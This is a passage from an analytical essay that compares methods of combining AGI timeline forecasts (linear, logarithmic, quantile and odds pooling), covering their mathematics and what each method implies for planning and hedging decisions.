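Mennen argues for the linear pool by supposing that you have several models and think one of them is roughly correct. You don't know which, and the others add no useful information. Averaging the probabilities then follows from ordinary probability theory. The chance of AGI by a given date is the chance that the short-timeline model is right times the probability it gives for that date, plus the chance that the long-timeline model is right times the probability it gives. If the two models are equally likely to be right, this is the same as choosing between them by coin toss.

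People often complain that the linear pool hardly changes when a low probability becomes more extreme. In the confident pair, the long-timeline forecaster gives a 0.06% chance of AGI by the start of 2032. If she said one in a billion instead, the pool would still give about 34%. People who make this complaint think that someone who says one in a billion must have a good reason.

Mennen replies that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Suppose one expert thinks a coin is fair, and so gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million. A second expert gives one specific sequence a probability of 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, although the first gave the more extreme number. Mennen adds that an unreliable source can shift an average of probabilities only so far, because probabilities are bounded, but can shift an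 average of log-odds without limit. For decisions, the chance that the higher forecast is right usually matters more than exactly how low the other one is.

The argument also requires that the forecasts contain no evidence about which model is right. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who watch the same evidence accumulate, each stopping at a random moment that nobody else knows. The expert who stops last knows the most, so that expert's forecast is the best one to copy. Experts who stop later also tend to give more extreme probabilities, so the extremity of a forecast is a clue to how much the expert knows. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that the commenter's model provided compelling reasons for this.

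Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100 and the ticket looks like a bargain. Someone else pointed out that the same numbers could come from ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. Nine might guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether the tenth person is mistaken, as in the lottery example, or the best informed, as in the virus example.

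The linear pool is also a poor choice when the forecasters have independent evidence. In Mennen's example, an event starts at 50%, and two experts with independent evidence each lower it to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, which combines to 9 to 1, so the probability should be 10%, but the linear pool gives 25%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* has a similar example with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and sees no monster, so she gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert looks under the second bed and does the same. Anyone who trusts both should be nearly certain that the monster is under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed 49.98%.

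The confident pair could be in the same position if the short-timeline forecaster has good evidence against the 2040s and later, and the long-timeline forecaster has separate, equally good evidence against the next several years. The probability of AGI in the years between should then be far higher than the 9% the linear pool gives. If instead each forecaster is confident because of a model of AI progress, and only one of the models is right, 9% is correct.

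## What does logarithmic pooling produce?

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the two densities at each date. With equal weights this is the square root of their product. The resulting curve has an area of less than one whenever the forecasters disagree, so it needs rescaling:

$$f(t) = c\,\sqrt{f_1(t)\,f_2(t)},$$

where $c$ is whatever constant brings the total probability to one. With unequal weights, the square root becomes $f_1^{\,w} f_2^{\,1-w}$.

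The constant cancels when you compare two dates, so the ratio of the pool's densities at those dates is the geometric mean of the two forecasters' ratios. In the confident pair, the short-timeline forecaster's density is 13 times as high at 4 years as at 10, while the long-timeline forecaster's is 62 times as high at 10 years as at 4. The long-timeline forecaster's preference is stronger, so the pool favours 10 years by about two to one.

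Unlike quantile averaging, logarithmic pooling gives the same forecast whether you measure the wait for AGI in years, in log years or as a speed. This is because a change of scale multiplies both densities at a date by the same factor, and so multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too.

### Two lognormals make one

Write $x$ for the logarithm of the waiting time and $\mu_1, \mu_2$ for the logarithms of the two medians. Multiplying the lognormal densities and taking the square root gives

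$$\sqrt{f_1 f_2} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{t}\exp\!\left(-\frac14\left[\frac{(x-\mu_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{(x-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right]\right).$$

The exponent is still a quadratic in $x$, so the pool is another lognormal. Matching the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x$ gives its spread and its centre:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{\mu_1/\sigma_1^2+\mu_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

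A forecast's precision is one over its variance. The pooled precision is the average of the two precisions, and the pooled centre is the average of the two centres weighted by precision. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general version, in which forecasts from the exponential family (a large class of curves that includes the bell curve) pool to another member of that family.

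| Logarithmic pool of | Median wait | 80% interval, in years | 80% interval, in dates | Chance of AGI by the start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pair | 10 years | 2.8 to 36 | late 2029 to early 2063 | 24% |
| Confident pair | 10 years | 5.3 to 19 | early 2032 to late 2045 | 8% |

When the two forecasters are equally confident, as in both pairs, logarithmic pooling gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of their dates. The pooled $\sigma$ equals the forecasters' own $\sigma$, so in ratio terms the pooled forecast is no wider than either original forecast. The formula for the spread doesn't include the distance between the medians. Forecasters with medians of 1 and 100 years and $\sigma = 1$ would produce the same pool as the broad pair.

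The disagreement does leave a trace in the constant $c$. For two forecasts with the same $\sigma$,

$$c = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 if the forecasts are identical, 1.5 for the broad pair and 5.4 for the confident pair. Anyone who publishes only the rescaled curve has thrown this number away.

### Where the probability goes

At the start of 2037, ten years out, both forecasters in the confident pair and their linear pool have a density of about 1.5% per year. The logarithmic pool has 8% per year, because rescaling multiplies the geometric mean of the two forecasters' densities by 5.4 at every date.

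The logarithmic pool gives AGI a 67% chance of arriving in the ten years from 2033 to 2042, while the short-timeline forecaster gives 21% and the long-timeline forecaster gives 18%. The forecasters' 80% intervals leave a gap between them from mid-2034 to early 2040. Each forecaster gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving in that gap, compared with 33% under quantile averaging in years and 42% under logarithmic pooling. Both methods move probability into the gap, and logarithmic pooling moves more.

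Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, credit Abbas with the result that the logarithmic pool is the distribution with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the experts' forecasts. The divergence to a forecast is the average, over dates drawn from the pool, of the logarithm of the ratio of the pool's density to the forecaster's. It becomes very large if the pool puts much probability where a forecaster puts almost none. The pool therefore puts little probability on the early 2030s, which the long-timeline forecaster nearly dismisses, and on the 2050s, which the short-timeline forecaster nearly dismisses. The linear pool instead minimises the average divergence from the forecasts to the pool, with dates drawn from the forecasts. That divergence is large if the pool puts almost no probability on dates that either forecaster takes seriously.

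The logarithmic pool also has one peak where the linear pool may have two. Carvalho and colleagues prove that if every forecast is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density only bends downward, the logarithmic pool is too. They also prove that no other pooling method guarantees this. A log-concave curve cannot have two peaks. Bell curves are log-concave, so on the log scale both pairs' logarithmic pools have a single peak at 10 years. In calendar time, the confident pair's pool peaks in late 2034. The short-timeline forecaster is 91% sure AGI will exist by then, and the long-timeline forecaster is 99% sure it won't.

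Much of this depends on the bell curve's thin tails. Suppose we replace each bell curve in the confident pair with a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, keeping its centre and scale. The t-distribution has a similar hump but much fatter tails, so it represents a forecaster who allows more for being badly wrong. Each forecaster still gives 2033 to 2042 a chance of 18% to 20%, but the logarithmic pool now gives it 29% instead of 67%. On the log scale, the pooled curve is almost flat between about 5.6 and 18 years, with a slight dip in the middle.

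So the 67% mostly reflects how firmly each forecaster dismisses the other's dates, and very few people have thought hard about whether their probability for an outlying decade should be 1% or 0.01%. In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, the statistician Dennis Lindley worked on a closely related problem, in which several people each state a mean and a standard deviation for the same quantity. The usual solution assumed bell curves, but Lindley argued for t-distributions.

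### Why favour what neither expert rules out?

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, defends the logarithmic pool using the example of a monster under one of three beds. The linear pool gave 49.98% to the third bed, which neither expert had checked. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, and 2.7% to each of the others. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to low probabilities than the linear pool does, which is an advantage because experts often report a low probability after finding something out.

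By Bayes' rule, an expert's log-odds after seeing evidence are her earlier log-odds plus a number measuring the strength of the evidence. If the experts all started with the same log-odds, the average of their updated log-odds is what an expert with that starting point would have after seeing evidence of average strength.

According to Neyman, whether to average experts' evidence or add it up depends on whether they saw the same evidence. For example, two people start out knowing nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each sees it land heads once, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Their combined forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 3/4 if they saw different flips. The logarithmic pool gives 2/3 in both cases. Even in the bed example, its forecast is not confident enough, because the two searches were separate, and adding their evidence would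 give the third bed about 99.8%.

If the forecasters in the confident pair began with no view on even the order of magnitude of the wait, and then collected entirely separate evidence, combining their forecasts correctly would mean adding the precisions. The result would have a median of 10 years and give 2033 to 2042 an 83% chance, so the logarithmic pool's 67% would be too low.

Logarithmic pooling is unsuitable when the experts rely on rival models. Suppose instead that neither expert has looked under any bed. One trusts a theory that monsters like the bed by the door, and the other trusts a theory that they like the bed by the window. Each gives her favourite bed 89.9%, the other expert's favourite 0.1%, and the third bed 10%. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 62.5%. If one of the theories is right and we can't tell which, the third bed should get 10%, because both theories give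 it that probability.

The arithmetic is the same as in the first story, but here the 0.1% comes from the theory rather than from a search, so it is not evidence if the theory is wrong. For example, a forecaster might give AGI almost no chance before 2035 because she thinks current methods lack some essential ingredient. If she is wrong about the ingredient, there is no longer a basis for her low probability for the early 2030s, but her error doesn't make 2037 more likely. With two rival models, one of them right, the chance of AGI arriving from 2033 to 2042 is 19%.

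Neyman and Roughgarden say that a sensible aggregate in the bed example should arguably put nearly all the probability on the third bed if both experts are calibrated. That condition is hard to meet when experts disagree this sharply. Suppose two calibrated forecasters issue forecasts like the confident pair's equally often. Whenever the two forecasts coincide, the outcome counts toward both track records, so each forecast can coincide with the other at most 7% of the time, which is the area under both density curves. If they coincide more often, at least one forecaster isn't calibrated.

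When calibrated forecasters clash at that maximum rate, the outcomes fall mostly between their favoured dates, as logarithmic pooling implies. The middle is therefore a good bet when two people with excellent records occasionally clash. But if two schools clash over one technology after another, they cannot both be calibrated.

### Pools and scoring rules

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* relates the choice of pooling method to how forecasts are graded. A proper scoring rule is a grading formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating their real probabilities. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The quadratic rule penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

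The paper matches each scoring rule with a pooling method. The quadratic rule goes with the linear pool and the logarithmic rule with the logarithmic pool, and these are the two best-known rules and the two best-known pools. In the paper's argument, a client pays you according to a scoring rule. You know nothing about the subject, so you hire experts and pay each of them by the same rule, multiplied by her weight. If you submit the matching pool of their forecasts, you make the same profit whatever happens, and no other forecast guarantees you as much.

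Under the logarithmic scoring rule, your profit follows from the definition of the pool. If AGI arrives at $t$, you receive $\ln f(t)$ and pay out $\tfrac12 \ln f_1(t) + \tfrac12 \ln f_2(t)$, which leaves $\ln c$. This profit is 0.42 for the broad pair and 1.68 for the confident pair, whenever AGI arrives.

The guarantee concerns the margin over the experts' average score, and that average can be very low. If AGI arrives at the start of 2031, the short-timeline forecaster's median in the confident pair, the logarithmic pool scores $-3.3$ and the linear pool $-2.3$. At the start of 2052, the scores are $-5.1$ and $-4.1$. The logarithmic pool wins only in between, as at the start of 2037, when it scores $-2.5$ and the linear pool $-4.2$. So even a client who pays by the logarithmic rule should want the linear pool if exactly one forecaster is right, because the linear pool then states the correct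 probabilities, which have the best expected score under a proper rule.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts, as far apart as 10% and 1%, but under the quadratic rule they are nearly the same. Because each pool matches one of these rules, choosing between the pools partly means choosing how much that difference should matter. The answer may differ between someone deciding whether to buy catastrophe insurance and someone deciding on a pension.

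### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose the short-timeline forecaster is confident, with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the long-timeline forecaster is not, with $\sigma = 1$. Their precisions are 4 and 1. Each forecast has a weight of one half in the pool, but the short-timeline forecast gets 80% of the weight on the centre:

$$\mu = 0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln 25,$$

which gives a median of 5.8 years. The linear pool's median for the same two forecasts is 7.4 years.

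Both pools favour the more confident forecaster, but the logarithmic pool does so more strongly. For two lognormals with equal weights, the linear pool's median weights the log medians by $1/\sigma$, while the logarithmic pool's median weights them by $1/\sigma^2$. Halving one forecaster's $\sigma$ therefore doubles their relative weight in the linear pool's median and quadruples it in the logarithmic pool's.

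| $\sigma$, short / long | Short forecast's weight on the centre, logarithmic pool | Median, logarithmic pool | Median, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 1 | 94% | 4.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 / 1 | 80% | 5.8 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1 / 0.5 | 20% | 17.3 years | 13.6 years |

Precision weighting is reasonable if the stated spreads are accurate. A thermometer that is usually right to within half a degree should count for more than one that is usually right to within a degree. But forecasters choose their own spreads, and nobody has a track record on AGI that would show whether those spreads are justified. Under this pool, a forecaster can most easily gain influence over the combined forecast by being overconfident.

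You could give both forecasters equal influence over the median again by weighting the confident one at 20% and the other at 80%. The median then returns to 10 years, with $\sigma$ at 0.79. These weights are far from equal, but they may be closer to what someone means by counting a peer's opinion equally.

Carvalho and colleagues also discuss choosing the weights that make the pooled forecast as spread out as possible, for cases where you know almost nothing about the experts' reliability. Here that would give all the weight to the long-timeline forecaster and none to the confident one. They prefer to treat the weights as unknown and learn about them from data, which is sensible where data exist, as they do for the animal populations and epidemics to which people have applied these pools.

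### The veto

A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero, so if one forecaster gives a date no chance, the logarithmic pool does too, however small her weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with linear pooling, which keeps open any value that at least one expert finds plausible. The paper combines the views of eight experts on where American steel goes.

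Suppose the long-timeline forecaster in the broad pair considers AGI before 2040 impossible. The pool then assigns zero probability to every year before 2040, even if the long-timeline forecaster has only 1% of the weight and the other forecaster thinks AGI is 88% likely to arrive by then. If the other forecaster were also certain that AGI would arrive before 2040, the product of the two densities would be zero everywhere and couldn't be rescaled into a pooled forecast. Carvalho and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, in which one expert is certain of a single value and the pool gives that value whatever the weights.

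"Never" works the same way. If one forecaster gives it 20% and the other gives it none, the logarithmic pool gives it none.

An analyst can ban forecasts of zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, compared with 25% for the linear pool. If the first expert said one in a million, the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.1%. They again defend this behaviour by appealing to calibration, since a calibrated forecast of 0.1% must rest on very strong evidence, while a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question provides no evidence either way.

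They needed that assumption for their main result, which concerns learning the best weights from experience. Without it, an adversary can defeat any learning method by having one expert assign a tiny probability to something that then happens. The result still holds if experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. In the confident pair, the long-timeline forecaster gives a 0.06% chance of AGI by the start of 2032. If the evidence justified 6%, she would be understating the probability by a factor of 100, and a good part of that error would carry over into the pooled forecast.

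### Pooling the odds date by date

People often pool forecasts one question at a time. They might take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds of "AGI by the end of 2030", then do the same for 2040 and 2050. This method, the date-by-date odds pool, is identical to logarithmic pooling for any single yes-or-no question, and people tend to use the two names interchangeably. But the two methods produce different forecasts over a whole timeline.

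For the broad pair, the forecasters' probabilities of AGI by the end of 2030 are 50% and 3.3%, or odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 29. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 5.4, a probability of 15.7%. Pooling the densities logarithmically produces a lognormal with a median of 10 years, which gives a probability of 18.0% by the same date.

| | Logarithmic pool of densities | Date-by-date odds pool | Linear pool |
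|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pair, AGI by the end of 2030 | 18.0% | 15.7% | 26.7% |
| Confident pair, AGI by the end of 2030 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 25.0% |
| Broad pair, 80% interval in years | 2.8 to 36 | 3.1 to 32 | 1.7 to 59 |
| Confident pair, 80% interval in years | 5.3 to 19 | 6.3 to 16 | 2.6 to 38 |

The odds pool is a valid forecast, with a cumulative probability that never falls. Its median is also 10 years for both pairs, but it is even narrower. For the confident pair, it puts 82% probability on the years 2033 to 2042.

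The two differ because logarithmic pooling lacks the marginalisation property, so adding up the years before pooling changes the answer. With two periods, before 2031 and from 2031 on, logarithmic pooling gives the first period 15.7%, the same as the odds pool. Splitting the second period at the start of 2052 leaves the forecasts unchanged, but the geometric means for the three periods are now 12.9%, 46.7% and 12.9%. These add up to 72.5%, and rescaling them to total 100% gives the first period 17.8%. With ever shorter periods, this figure approaches 18.0%.

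The same effect can be much larger than a couple of percentage points. Suppose both forecasters in the confident pair think there is a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, and spread the other 90% over their usual dates. If they forecast only whether AGI will ever arrive, both give 90%, and any of these methods returns 90%. But pooling their full forecasts logarithmically raises the probability of "never" to 37%, far above what either forecaster believes. The rescaling inflates this outcome because they agree on it and on little else. For the broad pair, the figure is 14%.

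Dong and colleagues report that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, answered this criticism by arguing that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so there is no reason to demand that it behave like one. They also report a point from O'Hagan and colleagues that no formula can both have the marginalisation property and give the same result whether people pool before or after updating on new evidence. The linear pool has the first property and the logarithmic pool has the second, so neither would satisfy a critic who insists on both.

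Lindley's reply works well for a committee or government agency that needs a summary of expert opinion. It works less well for equal-weight conciliation, where each forecaster is supposed to adopt the compromise as her own belief. She can do that without contradicting herself, since the pooled lognormal is an ordinary probability distribution. But she would have to explain why she now gives "never" 37% after meeting a peer who, like her, gave it 10%, and their disagreement about which decade AGI will arrive in is a weak reason for the increase.

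## How far do the methods differ on the years that decisions depend on?

People who plan around a timeline forecast usually need the chance that AGI arrives by a particular date, rather than the forecast's median. A government deciding whether to write emergency plans needs to know how likely AGI is within a few years, and a foundation paying for a 25-year research programme needs to know how likely the programme is to end before AGI arrives. The table compares the methods at 2, 4, 10 and 25 years after the start of 2027.

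| Chance that AGI arrives by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 | 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pair, linear pool | 12.5% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Broad pair, logarithmic pool | 5.4% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Broad pair, date-by-date odds pool | 4.2% | 15.7% | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Broad pair, quantile averaging | 2.4% | 9.9% | 35.5% | 70.7% |
| Confident pair, linear pool | 4.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
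| Confident pair, logarithmic pool | 0.1% | 3.3% | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Confident pair, date-by-date odds pool | 0.01% | 1.1% | 50.0% | 98.9% |
| Confident pair, quantile averaging | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 22.9% | 86.2% |

The first three methods have the same median for both pairs, the end of 2036, so comparing only medians would not show how they differ on earlier years. The linear pool's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is more than twice the logarithmic pool's for the broad pair, and more than 60 times the logarithmic pool's for the confident pair.

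The methods also differ on the distant years. The linear pool gives about a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2051, whichever pair you use. The logarithmic pool gives 18.0% for the broad pair and 3.3% for the confident pair.

The gap between the broad pair's linear and logarithmic pools peaks at about 9 percentage points, around mid-2030, but the ratio between them keeps growing for earlier dates. The linear pool's probability of AGI is 1.5 times the logarithmic pool's by the end of 2030, 2.3 times by the end of 2028 and 3.9 times by the end of 2027. Whether the difference is large therefore depends on whether a decision is sensitive to percentage points or to ratios.

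### A precaution with a threshold

Suppose a precaution costs \$20 million and prevents a loss of \$100 million if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, but does nothing otherwise. On expected value, it is worth buying only if the chance of AGI by then is at least 20%.

For the broad pair, the linear pool's 26.7% passes this test with an expected net gain of \$6.7 million, while the logarithmic pool's 18.0% fails it with an expected net loss of \$2 million. Two analysts using different pooling methods could therefore give opposite advice, even if they started with the same forecasts, weighted them equally and reported the same median.

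The choice between these two pools matters only if the threshold falls between the probabilities they give. For the broad pair, a precaution that cost \$5 million would pass under all four methods, and one that cost \$40 million would fail under all four. For the confident pair, the linear and logarithmic pools lead to different decisions at any threshold from 3.3% to 25.0%, so the choice affects far more decisions.

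With the broad pair, the \$20 million precaution falls just short of being worthwhile under the logarithmic pool, but it would be worthwhile if the short-timeline forecast had 54% of the weight instead of 50%. Under the linear pool, it is worthwhile as long as that weight is at least 36%. With the confident pair, the precaution would be worthwhile under the logarithmic pool only if the short-timeline forecast had at least 77% of the weight, which is far from equal.

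### Averaging what the forecasters expect to gain

The linear pool has a convenient property for decisions like this. Let $V(t)$ be the value of some action if AGI arrives at date $t$. Then

$$\int V(t)\left[\tfrac12 f_1(t)+\tfrac12 f_2(t)\right]dt \;=\; \tfrac12 E_1[V]+\tfrac12 E_2[V],$$

where $E_1[V]$ and $E_2[V]$ are the values the two forecasters expect. You can pool the forecasts and calculate the expected value, or let each forecaster calculate it and average the results.

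In the broad pair, the short-timeline forecaster expects a net gain of \$30 million from the \$20 million precaution, because she thinks a \$100 million loss is 50% likely without it. The long-timeline forecaster expects a net loss of \$16.7 million. With equal weights, the average is a gain of \$6.7 million, as before, because her expected gain is larger than the other forecaster's expected loss.

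So if both forecasters expect one option to do better than another, it also does better under the linear pool, but not necessarily under the logarithmic pool. For example, an investment of \$50 million that returns \$100 million if AGI arrives between 2033 and 2042 has a positive expected profit only if the probability of that is above 50%. The forecasters in the confident pair give that period 21% and 18%, so both would refuse. The probability is 67% under the logarithmic pool and 54% under quantile averaging, so the investment would look worthwhile under either method.

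Separate evidence could justify that advice, but if the forecasters trust rival models, the investment loses money in expectation whichever model is right.

### Ord's gamble and Ord's institution

The philosopher Toby Ord gives two examples in which different uses of a forecast seem to call for different averages. In the first, you can have 10 units of value for certain or take a gamble that could pay 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and the other gives it 0.1%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 units, so you should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5 units, so you should take the certain 10 instead.

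Ord thinks the ordinary average does better here. He then supposes that the second expert says one in a billion. The ordinary average barely changes, but someone using the geometric mean would now turn down the gamble even for a prize of 500,000. That seems crazy to him when one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

The second example reverses the ranking. One expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year, the other gives it 0.1%, and the value at stake is proportional to how long the institution lasts. The ordinary average of the two rates, 5.05%, implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years. Ord thinks the geometric mean is better; it is about 1%, which implies 100 years. He says the best method is to average the lifespans the experts expect, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years. That lifespan corresponds to an annual failure rate of 0.198%,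 the harmonic mean of the experts' rates.

So the ordinary average does best in one case and worst in the other. But applying the linear pool to the experts' full distributions of lifespans also gives 505 years. The 20-year answer comes from averaging the annual rates and assuming that the average holds forever. If one of the experts is right, it can't, because the true rate is either 10% or 0.1%, and every year the institution survives makes the lower rate more likely. Ord says he usually treats these cases as a mixture, in which either estimate might be the true one.

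It's easy to make the same mistake with AGI. Someone who averages two forecasters' annual chances of AGI and uses that average for every future year will expect AGI too soon.

Ord also imagines two surveyors inspecting a holiday rental. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says the chance is practically zero. It would be unwise to sleep there, even though the expected number of nights before it collapses is very large. The same mixture of the surveyors' forecasts supports both conclusions, just as someone might prepare for AGI by 2030 and also keep paying into a pension.

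Jaime Sevilla, who had recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, replied that the ordinary average is justified when the experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions. He thought this was an unstated condition of Ord's gamble. When each expert's forecast already takes the alternatives into account, Sevilla still leaned toward the geometric mean, though less confidently than before.

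He also objected to averaging expected lifespans. He thought you should combine the forecasts first and then calculate the expected lifespan, because an expected value discards information about how uncertain each forecast was. That rule is sound for the logarithmic pool, but the linear pool gives the same result in either order. Their disagreement about the institution therefore depends on whether the experts hold rival models or have each weighed all the evidence, whatever the forecast is for.

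### Hedging against early arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doesn't think officials can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

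He advises hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge so much that they are betting on early arrival.

The case for hedging depends heavily on the pooling method when the forecasters are confident. The confident pair's linear pool gives a 25.0% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which is higher than the risk in the mayor's volcano example, though over four years instead of one. The logarithmic pool gives 3.3%, and a planner could reasonably spend most of the budget elsewhere. Someone who uses the logarithmic pool should at least notice that it gives a very low chance of AGI by a date that one of two equally trusted forecasters considers an even bet.

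### Projects that take five years or more

Ord's example of a long project is writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect. His own forecast, which has a median of 2038, gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. If the book is worthless in that case and otherwise keeps its full value, its expected value falls by only about 20%.

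The same calculation for the broad pair leaves the book with 68% of its value under the linear pool, 76% under the logarithmic pool and 86% under quantile averaging. Few writers would change their plans over the difference between 68% and 76%. The two pools were also about 8 percentage points apart for the precaution, but the gap mattered more there because the precaution's value depends on the small chance that AGI comes early, while the book's depends on the larger chance that it doesn't.

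Longer projects depend on the later years of the forecast. For the confident pair, a research programme that produces benefits only after 25 years keeps 25.0% of its value under the linear pool and 3.3% under the logarithmic pool. The linear pool therefore assigns more value than the logarithmic pool to both urgent precautions and very slow projects.

Many projects keep producing value for as long as the world stays roughly as it is. For these, you need the expected number of useful years between completion and AGI. With the broad pair and a five-year project, the linear pool gives about 20 years and the logarithmic pool about 12. The linear pool gives the project a higher chance of finishing too late, but also a longer expected period of use because its forecast extends much further into the future. Most of those extra years are distant, so a planner who discounts the future heavily should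 care less about them.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue projects of this kind. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take timelines into account.

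### Probability and leverage

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord about the width of the distribution but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the risks, so each person's work will matter more. That work is also easier to target, because the companies and methods involved will resemble today's. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous too, and that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes soon.

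All of this concerns leverage, which is how much an action would achieve if AGI arrived at a given date, and doesn't make early arrival more likely. To choose between actions, you multiply the probability of each date by the action's leverage at that date and add up the results. Pooling applies only to the probabilities. A forecaster who moves her dates earlier because early arrival would be worse, and then gives early years extra weight in her planning, counts the same concern twice.

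In the precaution example, leverage changes the threshold but not the probability. If the \$20 million precaution prevented a loss of \$300 million instead of \$100 million, it would be worth buying at any probability above 6.7%. All four methods would then justify buying it for the broad pair, but only the linear pool would for the confident pair.

*Broad Timelines* suggests that much of the public argument confuses the two factors. People who warn about the next few years often mean that early arrival would matter enormously and has a decent chance, while those who talk about the 2030s and 2040s often mean that a later date is more likely. Ord's own forecast supports both claims.

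*Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives an example in which leverage reverses a decision. Someone could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective, but only until the end of 2036. If they expect AGI at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree would achieve exactly as much as five years with it.

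The essay then replaces the single date with weights for the share of important decisions about AI that fall in each period. It puts 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. A student who takes the degree misses the first period but contributes 40% more in the second. That gain is worth 18 points (40% of 45), more than the 15 lost, so the degree is the better choice. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, the first period's weight rises to 45 and the degree becomes much the worse choice. The factor of three is very rough, since it comes from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and the author says it may be totally wrong.

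To apply the broad pair to this example, you can weight each period by the chance that AGI arrives in it. This is a simplification, because the essay argues that important decisions come both before and after AGI. The linear pool gives 12.5% to the years before 2029 and 37.5% to 2029–2036, while the logarithmic pool gives 5.4% and 44.6%. Without adjusting for leverage, the degree is the better choice under both pools. With the factor of three, it is the worse choice under the linear pool (15.0 against 37.5) but still the better one under the logarithmic pool (17.8 against 16.1). Early work needs only 1.2 times the leverage of later work to outweigh the degree under the linear pool, but about 3.3 times under the logarithmic pool. The choice of pool therefore matters more to a planner who weights early years heavily, because the pools differ most, as a ratio, in those years.

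Short timelines may not offer more leverage than long ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later automation gives money, expertise and understanding more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that, if an AI takeover is prevented, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

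The note concludes that people who can start work on preventing takeover now have the most leverage if AGI comes within a few years, while funders have more if it takes closer to ten. For work on improving the future if no takeover happens, it favours timelines of more than ten years. These conclusions come from multiplying guesses together, and the note says that the same exercise on another day might have favoured the short timeline.

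Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), points out that the danger from AGI can be a reason to plan for either short or long timelines. If you think catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from AGI arriving unusually early, which is a reason to prepare for that. If you think catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that survive are probably those with more time, and your work may do more good there. Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of your forecast.

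For the broad pair, that date falls in the second half of 2031 under the linear pool and at the end of 2032 under the logarithmic pool. For the confident pair, the linear pool's date stays in the second half of 2031, but the logarithmic pool's moves to late 2034. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and thinks people with identical forecasts should plan for different dates. Staff at AI companies would prepare for AGI to arrive early, and high-school students would prepare for it to arrive later.

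## What happens when published AGI forecasts are combined?

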